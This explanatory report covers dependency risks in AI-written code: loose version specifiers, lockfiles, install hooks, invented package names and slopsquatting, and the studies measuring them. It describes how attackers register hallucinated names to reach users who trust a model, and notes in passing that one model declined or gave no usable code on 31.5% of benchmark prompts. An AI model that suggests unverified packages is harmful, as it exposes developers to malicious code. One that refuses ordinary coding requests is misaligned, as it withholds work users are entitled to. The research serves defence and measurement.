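# Why AI coding assistants leave loose dependency specifiers, missing lockfiles and unreviewed install hooks in generated packages

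## What happens between naming a package and running its code

A software package is a bundle of code published under a name and version number for other people to use in their own programs. Public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python, hold packages and let anyone download them by name. A package that a program uses is called a dependency. Until recently, a person nearly always chose a project's dependencies. Now a coding assistant, meaning any AI tool that writes code, often chooses them, and the person may never look at the choice. In early 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme case, in which the programmer describes what the program should do and accepts the generated code with little or no review.

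*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on security checks for AI-generated code, claims that assistants handle dependencies carelessly. It says that they often accept too wide a range of versions, that the project may keep no record of the versions it installed, and that nobody reads the scripts that run during installation. These faults arise at different steps between the prompt and the running program, and a very small project is enough to show all of these steps.

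### From the prompt to the manifest

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a web service that stores notes, like the notes-api project in Copes's programming tutorial *The package-lock.json guide*. The project directly depends on one package, Fastify, a framework for building web servers in JavaScript. Along with the program, the assistant writes a manifest, the file that lists a project's direct dependencies by name. For npm, this file is `package.json`, and its entry for Fastify is `"fastify": "^5.6.0"`.

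The left half is the package name. npm fetches whatever the registry holds under that name and cannot check whether it is the package the developer intended. The right half is the version specifier, which defines the acceptable versions. Here the caret allows later releases with the same first number, such as 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. Without the caret, `5.6.0` would be an exact pin, which accepts only that version. The reference page for npm's *package.json* lists more than a dozen other forms. An asterisk or an empty string matches any version, and `latest` matches whichever release currently carries that tag.

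A loose specifier is a missing specifier, a wildcard, a "latest" tag, or a range that admits versions nobody has published yet. By that definition the Fastify line is loose too, though much less so than an asterisk. Any count of loose specifiers will depend heavily on whether it includes carets.

The line can get into the manifest in two ways. The assistant can write it directly, in which case the version number is whatever the model produced. Or it can run `npm install fastify`. npm then looks up the release tagged "latest", installs it and adds the entry to the manifest, as a range unless the command asks for an exact version. The second route requires a coding agent, an assistant that also runs commands and edits files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey, puts the dividing line in the middle of its scale of autonomy. Up to level 2, a developer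 must still choose to install the package. From level 3, the agent may edit the manifest and install the package itself, so the package's code can arrive before anyone has seen its name.

A Python project usually lists its dependencies in `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`. In `foo>=1.3`, an example from the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*, `>=1.3` is the version specifier. The name a developer installs can differ from the name the program imports, so a project registered as "foo" may provide code that a program can import only as "bar".

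### From the manifest to files on disk

The command `npm install` starts the resolver, the part of a package manager that turns specifiers into one concrete set of versions. For the Fastify line, it normally picks the newest release the range allows. Fastify's own manifest lists further dependencies with their own ranges, and those packages have dependencies too. The packages installed this way, which the notes project never names, are called transitive dependencies. They run with the same access as the packages the project does name.

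npm's documentation works through a small case. Project A asks for B and C; B also wants version 1 of a package D, while C wants version 2 of D. npm installs both copies of D, one at the top level and one privately for C. A's manifest contains no mention of D, so no specifier in that file sets D's version. In the same way, removing the caret from the Fastify line would fix the version of Fastify and leave everything beneath it free to change.

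A lockfile is a generated file that fixes the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. npm writes one, `package-lock.json`, whenever it changes the installed packages or the manifest, unless someone has turned the feature off. Each entry also records the download address and a hash, a fingerprint of the file that changes if its contents change. According to npm's *package-lock.json* page, developers should commit the file (store it with the source code) so that colleagues and servers install exactly the same packages. Later installs reuse the recorded versions as long as they satisfy the manifest. In Python, a requirements file can do part of this job. The Python Packaging User Guide's *install_requires vs requirements files* describes such files as often holding an exhaustive list of pinned versions for a complete environment.

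An assistant that writes only `package.json` leaves no lockfile, because the package manager generates that file. The first install creates it on whichever machine runs the install, and someone still has to commit it.

### From files on disk to running code

Once the versions are settled, npm downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it into a folder called `node_modules`. Code from those packages can run at this point, before anyone starts the notes service.

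A package may declare install hooks, which are scripts that the package manager runs during installation. npm runs three in order: `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. It passes each one to the computer's command shell, so a hook can be any executable command and need not be JavaScript, according to npm's *scripts* page. npm tells package authors that the only valid use of `preinstall` and `install` is to compile parts of a package for the machine's type of processor. But a hostile package can use hooks to steal credentials the moment a developer installs it, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*.

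When Xie's paper appeared in April 2026, npm still ran every dependency's hooks automatically. GitHub, which runs npm, announced a new default in June (*Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026) and released it in version 12 in July (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). npm now skips a dependency's hooks unless the project has allowed them, so a hook that nobody has reviewed no longer runs by default. After an install, npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. Approvals are saved in `package.json`, where colleagues can see them. Older versions of npm still run hooks automatically.

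Python's nearest counterpart to an install hook is the build step that a source distribution needs before installation, which can run code from the package. A wheel doesn't need this step because the installer only has to move its files into place.

Finally, the developer starts the service, the program imports Fastify, and Fastify's code runs. Checkmarx, a security company, points out that blocking hooks does nothing at this stage, because importing a package runs any code at its top level. The new default still removes some exposure, because hooks can also run on machines that install the package but never import it, such as some build servers.

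### Applications and libraries

The notes service is an application because its developer deploys it and controls its installation. For a library, such as a date-formatting package that other programmers install, the advice on versions would be nearly the reverse.

npm leaves `package-lock.json` out of every package it publishes, and authors cannot override this. People who install a library therefore get dependency versions that their own resolver picks from the library's ranges. If libraries pinned exact versions instead, two that pinned different versions of the same dependency could not share a copy. The Python Packaging User Guide says that pinning is not best practice in the list of dependencies a project minimally needs, because it is overly restrictive and keeps users from benefiting from upgrades. It recommends known lower or upper bounds instead.

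The same caret can thus be good practice in a library and a weakness in an application that has no lockfile. Xie's claim does not distinguish between the two. A survey of generated code that treated them alike would record many faults in libraries that follow the standard guidance.

### Known-vulnerable versions and malicious releases

A version can be dangerous for two different reasons. A known-vulnerable version was released in good faith but has a published security flaw, often with a CVE number from the public catalogue of such flaws. A malicious release is a version that somebody published to harm the people who install it.

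GitHub treats vulnerabilities and malware differently in its advisory database. A vulnerability advisory lists the affected versions and the earliest version with a fix, so the remedy is to update, whereas a malware advisory lists no fixed version and the remedy is to remove the package. Malware also tends to fall outside the CVE system, as GitHub (2022) noted when it began publishing malware advisories. GitHub publishes these advisories automatically because a delay of days would help the attacker, while human curators check vulnerability advisories before they count as reviewed.

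Neither problem is rare. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 4,101 reviewed vulnerability advisories across a dozen ecosystems in 2025, about 15% of them (roughly 610) for npm. It also reports 7,197 malware advisories for npm that year, 69% more than in 2024. These counts don't measure how many projects installed the packages.

For someone choosing a version, what matters most is age. Researchers usually find a flaw after a version has been out for some time, and the repair comes in a newer one, so known-vulnerable versions tend to be old. Malicious releases tend to be new, because registries take them down once somebody notices. On March 31, 2026 attackers published a malicious version, 1.14.1, of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for making web requests. It carried the "latest" tag, so anyone who ran `npm install axios` without a version during a window of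 about three hours received it, according to Datadog Security Labs. A project that installed from a lockfile recording 1.14.0 did not. (GitHub's rule that malware has no safe version fits packages that were hostile from the start better than it fits this case, where the previous release was honest.)

A loose specifier lets the installer pick up a new release whether it contains a security fix or malicious code. A project that keeps the same exact pins for two years avoids every bad release published in that time, but it also keeps any flaws that people find in the pinned versions.

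### The VibeGuard evaluation

Xie's paper began with a packaging mistake that happened on the same day as the axios attack. Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code on npm with a 59.8 MB debugging file that exposed roughly 512,000 lines of source code. The tool's development lead had said that Claude Code wrote all of his contributions to it. Xie used this leak, other incident reports and published vulnerability data to draw up five categories of fault, including supply-chain risk, that are supposed to affect vibe-coded projects disproportionately.

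Supply-chain risk fits awkwardly among the other four. In Xie's account, the common thread is that something private becomes public, whereas a loose specifier lets outside code in. The single short paragraph on supply-chain risk gives no figure for how often specifiers are loose, lockfiles missing or install hooks unreviewed. Its one citation is for the axios attack, which shows the harm an unpinned dependency can cause but not how often assistants write one.

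The rest of the paper describes VibeGuard, a program that inspects a project just before publication and blocks it if it finds too many problems. One of its five scanners reads `package.json` and `requirements.txt` and checks for unpinned versions, missing lockfiles, install hooks and insecure web addresses. These checks reveal only a limited amount about dependencies. A project's manifest lists the project's own install hooks, but each dependency's hooks are in its own manifest. Most packages checked before publication to npm would never ship with their lockfile anyway, so a missing lockfile affects the package's developers, not the people who install it.

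Xie tested VibeGuard on eight synthetic projects, seven with planted faults and one clean. The tool made a yes-or-no decision for each project in each of five categories, 40 in all. It raised 17 correct alarms and two false ones, and correctly raised no alarm in the other 21 cases. It therefore had 100% recall, the share of planted faults it caught, and 89.47% precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Both false alarms came from the scanner for configuration files.

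Only two of the eight projects contained supply-chain faults, so the perfect score for dependencies is based on two correct detections. One of those projects had only supply-chain faults and produced 14 findings, four of high severity and ten of medium. The paper does not break them down into specifiers, lockfiles and hooks. Xie both planted the faults and wrote the scanner to detect them, and acknowledges that the recall figure is therefore an upper bound until someone runs the tool on production code.

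This is a reasonable first test of a scanner, but it cannot support the claim about assistants because Xie chose how many loose specifiers the test contained. VibeGuard also does not distinguish AI-generated files from human-written ones, so even a run on real repositories would need another way to establish who wrote each manifest.

The main findings of research on real projects concern other kinds of fault. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed vibe-coded applications it examined, with the risk concentrated in broken access control, injection and authentication failures. A comparable figure for dependencies would require having assistants build many projects, separating the applications from the libraries, and counting what is in the manifests. It would also require a comparison with projects that people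 wrote unaided, since a developer who types `npm install fastify` by hand also gets a version range.

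## How coding assistants choose package names

A language model writes a package name the way it writes everything else, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another from patterns in its training data. This usually works for a common task such as building a web server, because the training data contain many programs that use Fastify or a similar package. The data may contain few examples of an unusual task, and the model can then produce a plausible name that belongs to no package. It can get version numbers wrong in the same way. Nothing checks that the package exists unless the assistant looks the name up in the registry.

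A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. Slopsquatting is an attack in which somebody registers the invented name so that people who trust the model install the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" in April 2025, as Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*.

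The attack depends on models repeating the same invented name, and they often do. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Restricting the models to their most probable tokens did not lower the rate of invented names, so a wrong name is often the model's most likely answer. Yet models that invented names while writing code could often recognize invented names when asked. Three of the four models tested answered correctly more than 75% of the time when asked whether a given name was a valid Python package.

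### Four kinds of wrong name

A manifest can end up with the wrong name in four ways, and a registry lookup catches only some of them.

The model may invent a package name. The installer (npm for JavaScript, pip for Python) then reports that no such package exists, and the developer loses a few minutes. If somebody has since registered the name, the install succeeds. Most invented names are not misspellings of real ones. Of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, while 48.6% were at least six characters away from the nearest real name.

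The model may also use an import name where a package name belongs. For example, a Python program loads the image library Pillow with `import PIL`, but `requirements.txt` must list it as `Pillow`. Checking that the name exists on PyPI does not reliably catch this mistake, because PyPI can have a different project under the import name, as it does for PIL.

Some names are real but belong to another ecosystem, such as an npm package in a Python project. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts these as hallucinations. In the 2024 tests, 8.7% of the invented Python names matched real npm packages, while less than 1% matched packages in eight other registries combined. npm holds millions of names, so some matches may be coincidental. A developer who searches the web for such a name will find a real project, which makes the error harder to notice.

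Finally, a lookup can confirm that a package exists in the right registry, but not that it is a good choice. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists what a developer has to decide besides the name: whether the task needs an outside library at all, whether the project already has one that would do, and whether to accept only trusted publishers.

### Rates in 2024 and 2026

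Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large measurement of invented package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python. The rate was higher in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%). These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and are now out of date.

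Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts through five newer models in April 2026, producing 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in earlier versions. For this version, Churilov checked each candidate name against the live PyPI and npm registries, using two lookup methods per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if every check showed it was absent. A name registered after the model produced it still counted as invented.

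| Model | Python, share of mentions | JavaScript, share of mentions | All mentions | All generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The last column gives the share of responses with at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mention and the lowest by response because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

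DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate similar to those of the commercial models. But it is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study, so its result is weak evidence about the small models that people run on their own computers. The two studies also collected names differently. Spracklen's team got most of theirs by asking each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov read them from install commands and import statements. The best rates in the two studies, 3.59% and 3.63%, are nearly identical, but this may be a coincidence caused by the different methods. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have entered the newer models' training data, which would lower the 2026 rates.

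Every model tested now invents package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of 2024. Churilov suggests that Python's mix of naming styles gives models more ways to form a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap could come from the measurement. Python import names often differ from package names, while JavaScript's normally match, and Churilov's correction covers only about 1,157 common import names. Rarer mismatches still count as inventions, which raises only the Python rate.

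All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. In 2024, 81% of distinct invented names had each come from only one model. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation that refer to a package informally may have reached every provider's training data, or that the models may be extending a real naming convention too far. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. A malicious package registered under any of the 104 could reach users of models from four companies.

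### Correct code that counted as an error

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, and a longer list of 127 shared names. The largest reason was that the earlier method miscounted import statements in correct code. An import statement names a module, and the method looked up that name in a list of packages. If the package had a different name, the method counted the module name as invented, even though the program would have run.

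The fourth version excludes a name if it appears only in import statements and a published table links it to a package that exists. A name the model also used in an install command still counts, because the installer would fetch whatever the registry holds under that name. This rule removed between 144 and 207 mentions per model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and import names accounted for 189 of the 296 removed. Most of the rest were packages that already existed or strings that no registry would accept as a name. Overall, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Twenty-six names left the shared list because the models had used them only in correct import statements.

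Other studies have similar problems. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average hallucination rate for eight models, some of them very small, rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if the count includes modules from Python's standard library, which need no installation. Churilov's candidates included no standard-library modules.

What counts as an invalid reference matters even more in the programming language Rust. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports that 22% of the 48,494 package references in its main test were invalid. Nearly half of the invalid references were to modules that exist inside Rust's standard library or another package, which the model had treated as separate packages. A reference in Rust source code also doesn't trigger a download, because the developer has to list the package in the manifest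 first. The 22% therefore mainly measures code that won't compile, and comparing it with Churilov's figures doesn't show that Rust is five times as dangerous.

### How much depends on the prompt

How often a coding assistant invents package names can depend more on the user's request than on the choice of model. Hillah and colleagues gave six models two sets of Python tasks. The first set came from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks that mostly need well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 programs imported an invented package, though two correct import names failed a plain lookup. The second set asked for niche or nonexistent libraries, and 244 of the 600 programs contained an invented import.

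Two of the six models also appear in the other studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented no package names in 189 realistic tasks, but about 5% of its Python responses to Churilov's prompts contained an invented name. CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, also invented none in the realistic tasks, but its rate for Python in the 2024 tests was 26%. Half of the prompts in Churilov's study and the 2024 tests came from descriptions of the 5,000 most popular packages in each registry, many of which are specialized. The models Churilov tested invented about 5% of the packages they mentioned on these prompts, compared with 2% to 3% on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow.

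In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 prompts of deliberately varied difficulty for Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a developer to run locally, and checked each answer with a detector. If the detector flagged a package, the model got a second attempt, and a second flag counted as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 10% on routine work and from 40% to 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented names, for example by asking for the newest and most capable library for some purpose. Ten prompts asked directly for a made-up package. The model used the exact name once, a close variant three times, and real alternatives in the other six cases.

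These failure rates are not comparable with Churilov's because half of the flagged names exist on PyPI. The detector flagged them for having few visible maintainers or no GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu describe them as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But six of these names are the ordinary import names of real packages, and they account for 54 of the 90 flags in this group, including 36 for PIL. Many of the flags may therefore be false alarms caused by correct import statements, a mistake that Churilov had to correct. The rise from routine prompts to baits is more believable, since Hillah and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and a different detector.

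The risk of a wrong package name is highest when a developer asks for something obscure, very new or nonexistent. The developer is also least likely to recognize a wrong name in those cases.

### What happened to the invented names

An invented name only causes a failed install until somebody registers it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) within about six months. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Some of them may also be malicious, but researchers and defenders register such names too, to keep them out of use.

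An accident made it possible to test whether publishing invented package names attracts attackers. On April 29, 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, then published it by mistake the next day. It stayed public until November 7. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the current shared list and 24 of the 2,178 other names, about 1% in both cases. A stricter comparison, which matched names by length and by how often the models produced them, found that people had registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect on the registration rate, and the statistical margin rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. However, few attackers may have seen the list, since the public archive that contained it recorded only 20 downloads.

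The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had already replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders, so those names existed when the models suggested them and were not hallucinations. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems right for any of the ten that PyPI would let someone register again, but not for the names npm now holds.

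Registries block other names as well. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules let outsiders register 41 names on the earlier, longer list. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 16 npm names.

An invented package name causes harm only if a model produces it, somebody has already published malicious code under it, and a person or an agent installs it. Churilov measured the first condition and part of the second. None of these studies measured how often developers install the packages that models suggest, and an import statement alone does not install anything. Spracklen and colleagues cite some evidence that people do install invented packages. In an earlier test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package under a name that models had invented. People downloaded it, and other projects came to depend on it.

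Churilov's rates also leave out coding agents that can look up package names. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can choose another, but it no longer gets that error once somebody registers the name.

On this evidence, slopsquatting is a real but uncommon danger. A mentioned package has a 4% or 5% chance of not existing, and a far smaller chance of containing malware. By comparison, the malicious axios release of March 2026 reached people who had asked for the correct package.

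### Choosing among real packages

Most of the package names that models produce are real, but a real package can still be a poor choice. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a package for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Using NumPy in those tasks is not necessarily wrong, but an unneeded package adds code that somebody has to keep up to date.

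Suggesting a narrow range of packages has one security advantage. In the 2024 tests, models that suggested fewer distinct packages also made up fewer names. A model that always suggests the same 40 well-known libraries will rarely produce an unregistered name.

Coding agents working in existing projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) counted 3,988 different external libraries in the imports of 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes). Only 1.3% of the requests added a new dependency, so the projects probably already used most of those libraries.

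Agents also have instructions that discourage guessing. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* quotes a system prompt (the standing text a tool sends to its model) extracted from Claude Code. The prompt instructs the model to use the project's existing libraries and never to assume that a library is available, even a well-known one.

In a new project, an agent has no existing libraries to follow. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports on open-ended requests to Claude Fable, a newer model than any in Churilov's study. The model's most frequent choice, at 21.4%, was to write the code itself instead of naming a product or package, up from 11% two model generations earlier. Amplifying sells services to companies that make developer tools, so it has a commercial interest in how agents choose them. If the trend is real, assistants have fewer package names to get wrong,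 but the project's maintainers have to find and fix the flaws in the generated code themselves.

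## Which version specifiers assistants write

Xie claims that AI-generated version specifiers are often loose, and lists wildcards, "latest" tags and open-ended ranges. Several studies have measured part of this, but most record only whether an entry has a version at all, and an entry with a version can still be very loose.

### How each form picks a version

Most npm packages follow semantic versioning, in which the first number rises for changes that may break existing code, the second for new features and the third for fixes. Suppose a package has four published versions, 1.4.0, 1.4.2, 1.6.0 and 2.1.0, and a developer wrote a program against 1.4.0. The maintainers then publish a fix (1.4.3), a release with new features (1.7.0) and a release with breaking changes (3.0.0). The table shows which version a new installation selects before and after these releases, if the project has no lockfile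 and no other package restricts the choice.

| Specifier | Versions it accepts | Selected today | Selected after the new releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name (Python) | Any | 2.1.0 | 3.0.0 |
| `*` (npm) | Any | 2.1.0 | 3.0.0 |
| `latest` (npm) | Whichever release has the tag | 2.1.0 | 3.0.0 |
| `>=1.4.0` | 1.4.0 and everything above it | 2.1.0 | 3.0.0 |
| `^1.4.0` (npm) | From 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 | 1.6.0 | 1.7.0 |
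| `~1.4.0` (npm) | From 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 1.5.0 | 1.4.2 | 1.4.3 |
| `1.4.0` (npm) or `==1.4.0` (Python) | 1.4.0 only | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 |

In this example, a bare name, a wildcard, `latest` and an open lower bound all install 2.1.0 today, although the developer never tested the program with any 2.x release, and all install 3.0.0 later. They differ slightly. An open lower bound rules out versions older than 1.4.0. `latest` installs the version the maintainers have tagged, so it would still install 2.1.0 if they had published 3.0.0 as a preview and left the tag on 2.1.0.

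The caret and the tilde avoid breaking changes only if maintainers number their releases honestly, which npm does not check. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that attackers often disguise a malicious release as a small fix so that it spreads as widely as possible. For example, both `^1.14.0` and `~1.14.0` accept the malicious axios release 1.14.1.

Semantic versioning treats releases below 1.0 as unstable, so any of them may break existing code. For these versions, the caret therefore keeps the first nonzero number fixed. `^0.4.2` accepts 0.4.5 but not 0.5.0, so it behaves like a tilde. `^0.0.3` accepts only 0.0.3, so it works as an exact pin, and a survey that counted every caret as loose would misclassify it.

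Package managers can also interpret the same specifier differently. In npm, a plain `1.4.0` is an exact pin, but Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats a plain number as a caret range. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote `windows-sys = "0.59"` in a Rust project. This specifier accepts any 0.59 release, but not 0.60 or later, even though it looks like a pin.

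*SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) lists Python's own version operators. The nearest to npm's caret and tilde is `~=`, whose upper limit depends on how many numbers follow it. `~=1.4.0` keeps the version below 1.5, while `~=1.4` keeps it below 2.

`npm install` saves a caret range, but a bare package name in `requirements.txt` stays bare. Each new installation then takes the latest stable release, as *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) explains.

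### Requirements files and import comments

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models specify library versions in Python code. The researchers built a set of 1,000 tasks, called PinTrace, from Stack Overflow questions posted between January 2020 and January 2026. Each question had an accepted answer with valid Python syntax and at least one third-party library. The study also examined whether the versions were safe, so all 267 libraries in the tasks have at least one published vulnerability. The researchers balanced the sample to keep a few popular libraries from dominating it, though pandas still appears in 142 tasks and NumPy in 123.

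Ten models answered every question in two formats. In one, the model wrote the code and a `requirements.txt` file to go with it. In the other, it wrote only the code and added a comment with an exact version number next to each import. The share of library references with a version depended heavily on the format:

| Model | Requirements file | Import comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.45% | 95.18% |
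| Llama 4 Scout | 7.69% | 57.92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.48% | 91.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.45% | 88.43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 19.26% | 91.15% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.49% | 94.16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.49% | 62.29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.91% | 71.89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.34% | 70.26% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.19% | 26.83% |

GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. About 176 of the 2,728 library references in its requirements files had a version, compared with about 2,272 of the 2,387 in its import comments. The model could produce version numbers for these libraries, but it usually left them out of the file that controls installation. Package managers ignore comments, so the versions there would have had no effect unless somebody copied them into a manifest.

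Wang and colleagues conclude that the output format matters more than the model's ability. Nine of the ten models fit that account. Qwen3-30B, the smallest model in the study, shows the reverse pattern. It gave a version for about 1,598 of 2,700 references in requirements files but only 718 of 2,676 in import comments. The larger Qwen3-235B follows the usual pattern, so the reversal does not extend to the whole Qwen family.

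The study also doesn't make clear how directly the prompt for requirements files asked for versions. The methods section says the prompt told models to list each dependency with a version specifier, but the results section says the format allows models to leave versions out. If the instruction was explicit, GPT-5.4 failed to follow it more than nine times in ten, and a developer who simply asks for a requirements file might get even fewer versions. If it was vague, the low rates show how often models include versions without being clearly told to.

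A package name with no version is a loose specifier, so these figures give a minimum for the loose share. Across the ten models' requirements files, about 9,800 of 31,200 references (31%) had a version, so at least 69% were loose. The true share is higher, because Wang and colleagues counted a range such as `>=2.0` as a version. The prompt for the comments, by contrast, asked for exact versions only.

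The tasks were short, however, with a median of 16 lines of code in the accepted answers, and the models had no access to a package registry or an existing project. Models may write a requirements file for a few lines of code less carefully than an application's manifest. Wang and colleagues also found that many of the versions the models named had known flaws or failed to install.

### Versions in agents' pull requests

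Agents working on real projects specified versions much more often. Twist and Zhang studied 26,760 pull requests from five coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). The pull requests added 2,128 dependencies to the projects' manifests, of which 1,596 (75.0%) had a version.

| Language | Pull requests | Requests adding a dependency | New dependencies | With a version |
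|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 9 | 95 | 95 (100%) |
| Python | 7,190 | 200 | 1,237 | 1,020 (82.5%) |
| Go | 10,107 | 16 | 203 | 203 (100%) |
| C# | 1,983 | 120 | 593 | 278 (46.9%) |
| All | 26,760 | 345 | 2,128 | 1,596 (75.0%) |

The differences between languages reflect file formats more than agents' behavior. Go's manifest requires a version for every package, so an agent can't leave one out. In `package.json`, every dependency needs a value, but it can be a caret range, an asterisk or `latest`. Twist and Zhang don't say whether they counted the last two as versions. If they did, the TypeScript score would be 100% even if every entry were a wildcard.

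C# has the opposite problem, because newer projects can keep all their version numbers in one shared file and list only package names in the individual manifests. The study did not examine the shared file, so some of the 315 C# dependencies without a version may have had one there.

That leaves Python as the most informative row, because its manifests allow both a bare name and a version. Agents left out the version in 17.5% of new Python entries, compared with 41% to 94% of references in the PinTrace requirements files. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents do better because they can see the whole project and work directly with its manifests. When every other line in a file has a version, an agent adding a line has an example to follow. But the 1,237 entries came from only 200 pull requests, an average of six each, so a few requests that set up whole projects could greatly change the percentage.

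Twist and Zhang also compare their 75% with an earlier study of developers' conversations with ChatGPT, in which about 9% of exchanges about libraries mentioned a version. They acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable. A conversation about a library often has no reason to mention a version, whereas a manifest entry has a place for one.

### The missing npm packages

The TypeScript row is also weak because nine pull requests out of 7,480 is very few for a language whose projects tend to use many small packages. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, which drew on the same collection of pull requests, counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents across seven package ecosystems. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions. If even a tenth of those additions were npm packages, that would be about 2,400, or 25 times as many as Twist and Zhang found.

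Different samples can't easily explain this discrepancy. Twist and Zhang covered only four languages, which excluded 6,836 of the collection's 33,596 agent-written pull requests. To account for the difference, the excluded requests would have had to add an average of more than three dependencies each, compared with 0.08 for the requests they examined.

A more likely explanation is the way they searched for new dependencies. They looked for text patterns in diffs, which list the lines a pull request changes and a few lines around them. A dependency in `package.json` is written as a quoted name and value, like many other lines in that file. Only the heading of its block marks it as a dependency, and that heading may be too far away to appear in the diff. A search that relied on the heading would miss most packages added to existing projects but find those in new projects, where the diff contains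 the whole file.

The totals fit this explanation. Go manifests, like TypeScript ones, usually group dependencies in a block, and both languages have very few pull requests with many dependencies each, about 13 per request for Go and 11 for TypeScript. There are many more requests for Python, where every line of `requirements.txt` is a dependency, and for C#, where each entry carries its own label. These requests have about six dependencies each for Python and five for C#. The most common packages in the TypeScript requests, such as TypeScript itself, the build tool Vite and the code formatter Prettier, are also typical of a newly set-up project. Twist and Zhang accept that their method may miss some cases. They checked 100 diffs by hand for each language, but a sample of that size might contain hardly any new dependencies.

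The larger count may be too high. It averages nearly ten dependency changes per human-written pull request in the collection, compared with 1.6 per agent-written one. A few very large pull requests, or projects that repeat the same dependency in dozens of manifests, could produce such an average.

Whatever the true number is, the 100% for TypeScript is based on nine pull requests and can't represent how agents use npm. Twist and Zhang's figure of 1.3% for agents' pull requests that add a dependency is probably too low as well. Their 75% is harder to correct. Finding more npm packages would raise it, because nearly every entry in `package.json` has some value, but the higher figure would be no better a measure of how loose those values are.

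### Ranges inside the counts

Twist and Zhang, like Wang and colleagues, put an exact pin, a caret and an open lower bound in the same category, so an assistant that wrote `>=1.0` for every package would get a perfect score in both studies. The results show how often assistants leave out a version, but not how often the versions they include are loose.

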